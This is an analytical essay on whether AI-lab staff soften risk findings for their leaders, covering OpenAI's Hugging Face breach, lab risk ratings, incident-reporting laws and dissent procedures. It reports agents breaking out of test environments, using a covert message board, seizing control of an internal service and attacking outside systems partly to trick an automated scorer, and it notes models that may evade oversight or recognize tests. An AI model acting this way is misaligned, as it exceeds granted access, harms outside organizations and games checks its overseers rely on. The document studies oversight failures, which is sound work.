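|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
| June 27 | After an alert, responders found that agents in a hacking test were using the message board and misusing an internal service | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | The internal service had crashed, and responders found that an intruder had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline, blocked the flaws they had found and told the software's maker; tests resumed on July 7 |
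| July 19 | Another alert pointed to unusual account activity | They stopped the tests and, a day later, found evidence linking them to Hugging Face |

The break-in took place between July 11 and 13. OpenAI staff had seen the first sign more than six weeks earlier and had investigated an alert two weeks earlier. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarized the report as showing that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

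The responders knew about the message board on June 27. But according to OpenAI, on July 5 and 6 the board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". For more than a week, the information had not reached the people in the company who most needed it.

The on-call staff may have left the message board out of their summary, made it sound routine, or had no rule telling them to pass it on. Only the first two would be shading, and even then they may not have been trying to please anyone. A test of hacking ability is meant to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert from one is easy to dismiss as expected. OpenAI hasn't published the on-call staff's original notes, which would help settle the question.

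On the public evidence, the problem was missing monitoring and poor escalation rather than softened reports. OpenAI had monitored its models' written reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and much less in research runs like these. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening, so there was no report to soften.

OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. It says the new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a later replay put the warning more than 30 hours ahead. These estimates probably overstate the system's performance somewhat, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. The June alert also shows that a timely warning can have little effect.

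Another new rule addresses that problem more directly, because OpenAI now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, someone apparently needed a good reason to stop the test, but now they would need one to let it continue. Thiokol's engineers had been used to this same burden of proof before the Challenger launch, but it no longer applied by the night of the teleconference.

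### A warning that did reach the top

At least one warning reached OpenAI's executives in plain language. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (September 29, 2026) reported that, months before the breach, two employees emailed executives to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards as a result. OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

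In this case, management overruled a warning that staff had not softened. At least two people at OpenAI were willing to tell executives something unwelcome in writing. But the reply made management's top priority clear to them and to anyone else who heard about it. No public evidence shows whether the on-call staff in June knew that executives wanted the tests finished quickly, but if they did, they had a reason to let a suspicious test continue.

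OpenAI also initially dismissed reports from independent researchers who had found several security flaws at the company. Those researchers had no boss at OpenAI to please, so better reporting from staff would not have solved the whole problem.

### How the public account changed

OpenAI announced its role in the breach on July 21, a day after making the connection. In a conference talk on August 5, staff first described the agents' message board and revealed that the activity had begun in May, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The August 26 report added the signs that staff had seen and the decision not to stop the test in June. The two employees' emails became public only a month later.

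An early account is bound to leave things out because investigators don't know much yet. A few people at OpenAI knew about the events of May and June when the company made its first announcement, but the people who wrote it may not have. So the additions alone aren't evidence of shading, but they show how much each of the four choices can affect what readers conclude.

The start date is the clearest example. In its chapter on the break-in, OpenAI says the relevant events began on July 8, when the agents got back onto the internet, which would have given the company three days to prevent the attack. But the report's separate chapter on earlier events starts on April 20, when an agent first left an unexpected file on the internal service. From then, OpenAI had almost 12 weeks. At OpenAI's request, the outside investigation by METR and the safety group Redwood Research covered only July 7 to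 13, so the investigators didn't examine the weeks in which staff had missed the signs.

OpenAI also had to decide which events belonged to the incident. On May 26, agents in a different research run had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI treats this as unconnected to the July attack because it found no evidence of a link. That makes sense for tracing how the attack happened, but both events are relevant to how well OpenAI controlled its agents.

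The stated cause also varied. OpenAI blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible test questions and very persistent models, and said the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's report also mentions attempts to fool the scorer, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis, but looking up answers sounds less worrying than trying to hide how they were obtained.

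OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. That phrase is fair to the on-call staff, who couldn't have known what would happen in July, but less fair to the executives, because two employees had already told them that the monitoring was inadequate. Constantin reports that, according to a group of House Democrats, OpenAI left those warnings out of an August 31 reply to Congress. The omission made the company look more surprised than it had reason to be. Whoever drafted the reply may have left the warnings out deliberately, or may never have heard of them.

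### Anthropic and the other labs

Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their most advanced systems had also left test environments and attacked outside computers without the companies' knowledge, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times article. At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, the people in charge apparently had no timely report to ignore or soften. If four companies with different leaders all failed to notice such attacks, weak monitoring is a better explanation than any one leader's personality.

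The disclosures can't show which company had the most incidents. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI went back through months of its agents' activity and notified other organizations the agents had affected. This search increased its number of known incidents. Like Edmondson's open hospital units, a lab that searches its old logs carefully and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that doesn't.

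### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

The three say that OpenAI fired them on pretexts. Korbak says he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting work and didn't remove it when she asked. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a joint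 letter in which they wrote that dismissals like theirs "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". An internal memo told staff that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. According to Constantin, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with a researcher who was then at Redwood. That could be a sign of improper sharing, or that people were already afraid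 to leave a record.

OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Most of the researchers' former colleagues probably can't either, but they still have to decide what to do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee thinks there is a 10% chance that the company punishes people for speaking up, and that dismissals like these are three times as likely at a company that does as at one that doesn't. After the news, the employee should raise the 10% to 25%. If a company that punishes people for speaking up dismisses one in ten who raise a concern, the employee's own risk of dismissal for raising one rises from 1% to 2.5%.

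Suppose that losing the job would be 50 times as bad for the employee as keeping quiet about a minor worry. The employee will speak up only if the risk of losing the job is below 2%, so the news is enough to silence them. They would still report something ten times as serious, at a risk of up to 20%. Reports of small and uncertain problems therefore disappear first, such as a report of an agent doing something odd in May.

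This calculation doesn't depend on the true reason for the dismissals. If OpenAI is right, it may have had to act, but employees may still wrongly conclude that it punished dissent. The memo can't do much to correct that impression, since a company that had punished dissent would probably write the same thing. Specific evidence of the violations would be more convincing, though a company can have legal or privacy reasons to withhold it.

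### What happened afterwards?

There is very little evidence about whether staff became quieter. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues were afraid to speak up. The researchers were in touch with some of those colleagues, but they also had an interest in making that claim. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to say whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns.

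One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, has not come true. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside organizations that would assess the company's safety work from inside. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers told NPR the program fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. But that complaint is about outsiders' access, and it doesn't show whether employees are less candid with their managers.

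Staff had been fairly outspoken before October. In July, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. But the letter is weak evidence about everyday reporting, because signing with a thousand others is much safer than telling your own manager that a particular test should stop.

Even if OpenAI published the number of concerns staff raised each month, a fall after October could mean either that staff were afraid to report problems or that there were fewer problems. It would be more useful to know what share of the problems found by automatic monitors were also reported by staff, much like comparing injury logs with medical claims. A drop in that share would be harder to explain as an improvement in safety.

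### What the law requires

Some incidents must now be reported to a government as well as to managers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act largely follows it and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act has its own rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | What developers must report | Deadline |
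|---|---|---|
| California | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| European Union | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay; the code of practice gives 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |

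The California definition covers four kinds of incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and a developer's loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

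The Hugging Face breach caused no known deaths or injuries, so only the part about deception seems likely to apply, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it does. The agents tried to fool an automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. They were in a test of hacking ability, which is not obviously a test designed to bring out deception. Someone would also have to decide whether the risk had "materially" increased. On each of these questions, an employee who thought the company would rather not file a report could find a respectable reason not to file one.

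The deadline also depends on the start date, because California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. If that was July 20, OpenAI had until August 4. If the June 27 alert had counted as the discovery of a reportable incident, the deadline would have been July 12, in the middle of the attack. It probably didn't count, because no one had yet recognized a danger on that scale. A developer that is slow to recognize an incident therefore gets a later deadline. New York's "reason to believe" standard leaves somewhat less room for this.

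In Europe, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Deciding what counts as "serious" requires considerable judgment. The European rules also exclude models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI attributed most of the July attack to an internal prototype that it never intended to release, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, noted that Europe's rules may not cover it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part, so the company's duty to report could depend on how much of the attack it attributes to each model. California defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and an unreleased model can qualify.

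Regulators can question any of these judgments, but usually only after they learn that something happened. Hugging Face noticed the July attack and announced it, so it would have been difficult to keep quiet. The May and June events took place mostly inside OpenAI's systems. If the company had classified them as faults in a test, and no outside victim had come forward, a regulator would have had no report to check.

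## Is there evidence that it happens at AI labs, and which way does it push?

No published document shows that an employee of an AI lab softened a finding about risk because of what a leader wanted. The closest evidence is Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the staff whose answers had complicated the rule-out changed them after the company followed up, though some probably did so because they had misread the question.

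The other evidence is less direct. Insiders have described pressure, fear and disagreement at the labs, but have not pointed to a particular report that somebody altered. Research on auditors, forensic experts and engineers suggests that AI evaluators are susceptible to the same bias, but it doesn't show how often the bias changes a finding at a lab or in which direction.

### What insiders say

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that staff at both companies were afraid of unreleased models. According to the report, which Parekh (2026) also summarizes in the newsletter post *AI*, many employees no longer believed that their company could safely release its most capable models. The debate ranged from keeping future models for internal use only to whether to train new ones at all. *OpenAI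 and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that staff also accused management of putting the race to build the best model above safety.

These employees evidently haven't adopted their leaders' view, which counts against the idea that everyone at a lab comes to believe the answer its leaders would welcome. What they tell their managers is less clear. Two dozen sources aren't a random sample, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than most of their colleagues. If management has heard these fears and carried on, it has overruled its staff but has not been misled.

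Some dissent has been open. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Their replies are better evidence of candor than his resignation, because they spoke up without already planning to leave their jobs.

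So at least a few people at Anthropic will contradict their leaders in front of a very large audience. We can't infer much from that about routine reports. An employee might freely criticize the race to superintelligence and still soften a finding that would delay a colleague's launch.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited a fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% a fear of losing equity.

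The 82% is easy to over-read:

- The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy. Someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim therefore counts the same as someone who kept quiet about a weapons risk. Nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do.
- An employee who spoke up fifty times and kept quiet once belongs to the 82%.
- "AI workers" is a much broader group than the people who assess risk at the leading labs.

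The survey can also find only people who know they held something back, so it would miss anyone who had come to believe the welcome answer.

### Other explanations for an optimistic report

If a lab rates a risk as low and later evidence suggests it was higher, the people who wrote the rating may have been wrong for reasons unrelated to pleasing anyone.

| Explanation | Example from a lab | What would support it |
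|---|---|---|
| Honest uncertainty | METR's estimates of how much faster progress at Anthropic had become ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times | Equally skilled people who don't know the launch date disagree just as much |
| Weak tests | Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests meant to rule out automated research | The same tests mislead outsiders who have nothing to gain |
| Too little time | OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week | The same team finds more when it gets another month |
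| Information that never crossed teams | Some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders of incident response did not | The people who wrote the report had never seen the evidence |
| Views that staff already shared with the leader | People who think a lab's models are fairly safe may be more willing to work there | They held the same view before they joined |

Anthropic has been fairly open about the weakness of its tests. Its August 2026 Risk Report lists as limitations that its models may be better at evading oversight than the company believes, and may recognize tests more often. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would produce reassuring results for even the most skeptical evaluator.

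Haste can also lead a lab to undercount incidents. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. It wanted to disclose quickly, so it had used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which the company came across in August while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A faulty search is enough to explain the undercount, and the company published the correction itself. It might have found the mistake later if it hadn't been preparing files for an outside organization.

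A gap in Anthropic's safeguards is harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, a gap Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company introduced filters of this kind in May 2025, and the August report covered events up to mid-July 2026, so the gap was almost certainly open when Anthropic published its February Risk Report. If nobody who worked on the Risk Report knew about the gap, the report could have been too reassuring without anyone shading it. If somebody knew and left it out, that would be much closer to upward distortion.

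Shading is especially hard to tell apart from genuine agreement that staff already had with their leaders. People may choose work that fits their opinions, like the forensic psychologists Neal surveyed. Those who think AI is too dangerous to build may never apply to a lab, or may leave it. Suppose seven of a lab's ten evaluators put a risk at 5% and three put it at 25%, for an average of 11%. If those three resign, the average falls to 5%, even though nobody has changed their mind or understated the risk.

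Evidence for one of these explanations isn't evidence against shading, because weak tests and short schedules also make shading easier.

### Do leaders always want to hear "low risk"?

A lab can also gain from a high risk rating. Appearing cautious may win over regulators, customers and recruits who care about safety. A dangerous model is also a powerful one, and Fortune notes that skeptics suspect AI companies of talking about threats to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". But when he gave it, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so their leaders had a reason to want investors to think the technology was powerful.

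A lab may benefit most commercially from saying that its model is extremely capable and that the company has it under control. Staff who wanted to please management would then overstate what the model can do and understate the risk that remains after safeguards. This is a guess about motives, but it shows why management might welcome a high capability rating. It also matters for interpreting three ratings that seem to contradict the simple account that labs play down risk.

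In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, before it had determined whether the model required them. The safeguards were meant to keep people from stealing the model or using it to develop weapons of mass destruction. But the security plan involved more than 100 controls, and Anthropic admitted that its filters might sometimes block legitimate questions.

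Anthropic's decision to apply the stronger safeguards without proof of danger is only limited evidence that it wanted more than good news, because its policy required them unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had also expected the decision since its previous model, which gave it time to prepare. Its caution about this rule doesn't show that it was cautious about others. A critical post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, argues that the company changed an earlier commitment around the time of the same launch.

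Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In its report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it called the risk "very low but not negligible". By April 2026, it was calling the risk from a newer model very low but higher than before. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

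According to thezvi, most of the August report's argument supported a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. Someone trying to please a boss with good news would have chosen "very low". But thezvi also noticed that Anthropic rated one part of the risk, deliberately created misalignment, as "low" by itself. The total could hardly have been lower. thezvi was surprised by how many embarrassing details the company had volunteered, though this favorable impression depended on assuming that it hadn't left out the worst ones.

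METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think the new rating overstated the risk, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto their review, but it redacted nothing, and they kept their conclusions.

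A rating can also rise while staff consistently understate the risk. If they always report a risk as one step lower than they would on the evidence alone, a two-step rise in the risk still raises the reported rating by two steps. The higher rating also had limited consequences. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic had no plans to release its strongest internal model, Model 2, but described it as one of many exploratory versions it had never intended to release.

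OpenAI's finding about its Astra model disrupted the company's work more, but it still reached senior management quickly, and they acted on it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, partly from tests run in the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and by September 1 it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks.

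However, the evidence would have been hard to soften. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. These results leave an evaluator far less room for interpretation than three near misses in twenty runs. So the case shows that OpenAI's staff could report an obvious danger, but it doesn't show what they would have done with an ambiguous one.

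The rating didn't prevent the launch either. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", which also works as advertising.

By then the launch depended instead on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone had to decide whether that refusal rate was enough when combined with the other protections, such as monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced abilities. So once a lab has accepted that a model is dangerous, pressure to please may shift to the assessment of its safeguards.

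The three ratings suggest that the direction of pressure depends on how a finding would affect the lab at the time. Staff have the strongest reason to understate a danger when reporting it would delay a launch. They have much less reason if the lab has already paid for the safeguards, and may overstate a capability if a high rating would impress customers without delaying the launch. Nobody has tested this prediction at an AI lab.

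### How could anyone tell shading from error?

If evaluators are shading their assessments rather than simply making mistakes, their errors should follow the leader's wishes. Economists have found ways to look for this pattern in large sets of records.

Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied China's "death ceilings" in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017). From 2004, each province had limits on several categories of accidental death, and exceeding one could harm officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang found a sharp break at the ceiling, with many more reported totals just below it than just above. Careless counting wouldn't produce that pattern, because accidental errors are as likely to push a total above the ceiling as below it. Officials near a ceiling had an extra reason to prevent the next death, so some of the low totals may have been real, but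 the sharpness of the break suggests that they also manipulated the figures.

Researchers could look for the same bunching just under an AI lab's capability thresholds. Suppose they collected 20 independent results close to a threshold, and that without shading each result was equally likely to fall on either side. Fifteen or more would fall on the favorable side by chance only about 2% of the time, so a count that high would be good evidence that something was pushing the results that way.

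A lower count wouldn't show that the lab was honest. If evaluators shaded three in ten unfavorable results into favorable ones, 65% of all results would be favorable. A set of 20 would then include at least 15 favorable results only about a quarter of the time. Researchers would need about 90 results to have an 80% chance of detecting that much shading, with a similar risk of a false alarm.

Labs have published far too few comparable results for this. Each company issues only a few major assessments a year, and many of the scores in them are far from any threshold. Some thresholds aren't numerical, and others change, as one did in Anthropic's biology trial. Tests of the same model also aren't independent, because a model that does well on one will probably do well on the others. METR also reported that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found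 most informative in its October 2026 assessment.

The assumption that results are equally likely to fall on either side of a threshold is also doubtful. Models become more capable over time, so their results tend to move toward a threshold and then past it. A lab might also deliberately release a model just before it reaches the threshold, which would produce bunching even if every evaluator were honest.

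Another approach is to compare official forecasts with what employees predict when they are rewarded for accuracy. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed company, where employees bet on questions that mattered to the business. The markets beat the companies' expert forecasts, reducing the average squared error by up to 25%. But Google's markets were too optimistic, so private bets don't remove a bias that employees share.

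A lab could ask its staff to bet on whether outside testers will get past a model's safeguards within three months, and compare the odds with the official assessment. If the odds were consistently more worrying, employees would know something their reports left out. Matching odds would mean either that nobody was shading their reports or that staff had come to believe the welcome answer. Such a market also works only for questions that will be settled soon, which excludes most questions about rare catastrophes.

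The fears that Mills reported may not show a gap between private and official views, though they look a little like one. The employees were worried about releasing unreleased models in November, while Anthropic's "low" rating covered the models it had in mid-July.

Comparing drafts would come closest to showing the choice our hypothetical evaluator faced between "no clear evidence" and "could not exclude". Researchers could collect an evaluator's first notes and every later version, then ask readers who don't know the order which version makes the danger sound greater. Ordinary editing should strengthen some warnings and weaken others. If the changes mostly weakened warnings, and did so more often when a launch was close, that would be hard to explain as error.

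Outsiders can already make a limited comparison of this kind. METR (2026) published both its original review of Anthropic's February Risk Report and an updated one, with an appendix listing the differences. METR (2026) did the same for the report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing versions from February 11 and March 3. These show how an assessment changed after an outsider criticized it, but Anthropic's staff and managers had already agreed on the version they sent out. It would be more useful to compare an evaluator's notes with the summary that management received, but labs don't normally publish these. Even that comparison would miss an evaluator who had started to think of the near misses as flukes before writing the first note.

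## Which practices inside an organization reduce it?

To keep an evaluator from explaining away near misses, a company has to act before the evaluator forms a judgment. Hotlines, dissent procedures and laws against retaliation take effect after that, so they help only people who already know about a problem.

### Asking before anyone knows the welcome answer

The simplest remedy is to have evaluators record an estimate before they learn managers' views or the planned launch date. The best evidence for it comes from Wilks's study of auditors, who judged audit evidence to be more consistent with a partner's view if they learned that view first. Some forensic scientists recommend a similar method called linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner analyzes a fingerprint from a crime scene and records the result before seeing the suspect's print.

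The order also affects how much a company gains by asking more people. Suppose five employees each run their own tests, with independent errors and an error variance of 1. If they report before hearing from the boss, the average of their reports has an error variance of 0.2. If they all pick up the same hint first and give it a weight of 5/6, as the yes-man did, the average has an error variance of 3.48. A single report shaded this way has an error variance of 3.5, so the other four employees add almost nothing.

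A lab would struggle to hide a launch date from its own employees, but it could borrow evaluators from another team or show them test logs without saying which model produced them. Evaluators would still know that the company generally wants to launch. No lab appears to have published a trial of hiding launch dates from evaluators.

### Wording and answer scales

A company can easily improve on coarse answers such as "unlikely" by asking staff for a percentage, as METR suggested after Anthropic's survey. It can also settle the wording of conclusions before the tests begin. For example, a template might require the evaluator to report how many runs succeeded and how many came close, such as none and three out of twenty, and to add how often a model with a 10% success rate would fail all twenty. The evaluator would then not have to choose between "no clear evidence" and "could not exclude".

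An evaluator can still understate a risk by writing 5% instead of 20%. But a manager can compare 5% with a colleague's figure, whereas "unlikely" could describe either 5% or 20%. Templates also work badly for surprises, because nobody knows in advance which sentence the report will need.

A lab could measure how wording affects its staff's answers by randomly giving half of them one version of a question and half another. If 30% gave a worrying answer to one version and 50% to the other, the lab would need about 190 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

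### Formal dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two procedures for staff who disagree with it. *Chillin’ at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) explains that employees assigned to review a draft document can file a "non-concurrence". An employee or contractor can challenge an established agency position by filing a "differing professional opinion", and can appeal the resulting decision to the agency's top staff official.

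Non-concurrence could be useful at an AI lab because it applies while managers are still editing the report. If the evaluator in the invented example had to sign the vice president's version, they would see that the near misses were missing and would have to either object or sign anyway.

It is hard to tell how well the NRC's procedures work. In its own review, the agency judged the process sound (NRC, 2014). Staff had filed only 28 differing professional opinions in the preceding decade, although the agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year. They may settle most disagreements informally, or they may be afraid to file. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) points out that the number of filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so it doesn't measure effectiveness.

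Harrison's review for the NRC collected over 400 concerns about the two procedures. The agency's records confirmed the complaints about delays but contained no data for checking the others. NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only survey questions to measure the performance of their own dissent programs. The FDA's survey results improved after it made differing opinions more visible, though other changes could have contributed.

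Surveys suggest that having a dissent procedure doesn't remove fear. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that in 2015 only 68% of NRC employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. The figure comes from an NRC study of reprisal that the agency had refused to release to the group in April 2018 (NRC, *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, 2018). The study did not assess the dissent procedures, so it can't show whether fear would have been worse without them.

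The NRC has also long been trying to fix these procedures. Its Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) found long-standing weaknesses. In June 2025, former NRC commissioners, senior leaders and staff were still discussing improvements at a workshop described in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025).

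### Confidential reports in aviation

In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The accident helped persuade the FAA to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details. The FAA generally doesn't penalize an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI lab could offer similar terms to on-call staff who realize they dismissed an alert too quickly.

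People have filed well over a million reports, so evidently many people will admit mistakes on these terms. It is harder to show how much safer the system has made flying, because aircraft, training and warning equipment improved over the same period. NASA also cautions that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs.

Anonymity would be weaker in AI than in aviation, because only a few people may have worked on a test and a description of the model could identify the company. An evaluator who dismisses three near misses may also never learn that there was anything to report, whereas a pilot who descends too low usually finds out.

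### Psychological safety

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or contradicting the boss. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Amy Edmondson found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from mistakes. Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples in 2017 and found that people also shared more information where psychological safety was higher.

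These are correlations, and as with trust and candor, managers who act on warnings may be the cause of both.

Tests of interventions are less encouraging. A 2020 review by O'Donovan and McAuliffe of attempts to improve psychological safety and speaking up in health care found mixed results. In an experiment, Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned practicing anesthesiologists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation in which colleagues made questionable decisions. Those who attended the workshop first challenged the decisions no more than those who had not yet attended. Changing how managers respond to bad news might work better than training subordinates to deliver it, but the evidence for that is also mostly correlational.

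### Why open doors and devil's advocates may change little

An "open door" policy lets any employee take a concern to a senior manager, but the employee must first recognize a problem, think it worth the manager's time and accept the risk of raising it. A manager with an open door may therefore hear nothing and conclude that all is well, as the health-care executives in Tourish and Robson's study did.

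A devil's advocate is someone appointed to argue against a proposal. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking in a group than a devil's advocate did. Listeners can easily discount an argument if they know the speaker was assigned to make it.

Devil's advocates also depend on the information they receive. If their summary gives the finding as "no clear evidence" and omits the near misses, they can object that twenty runs are too few, but they can't ask about the three that almost succeeded. They would be more useful with access to the logs and the authority to rerun tests. Kroll and colleagues recommend incentives for habitual critics, senior safety roles and self-examination after near misses. These suggestions come from studies of disasters, so they are plausible but largely untested as remedies for shading.

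### What AI labs have adopted

In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it had done so only after press reports about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. The next summer's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also credited Anthropic with a public policy. That policy covers breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate internal policy covers other misconduct. Anthropic has also added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who are unsure.

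OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to discuss safety concerns through normal channels first, because judging such concerns takes a lot of context. Staff can also go to the compliance team at any time or use an anonymous Integrity Line. The compliance team then checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, but doesn't open a formal investigation as it would for misconduct.

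It is worth asking whether decision-makers who received a softened report had enough information. But the compliance team would find the missing near misses only if it compared the evaluator's notes with the final summary. Under the policy, staff who disagree with a decision are also asked to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent and sound reasoning. That is fair advice, though someone already half persuaded may take it as a reason to drop the matter.

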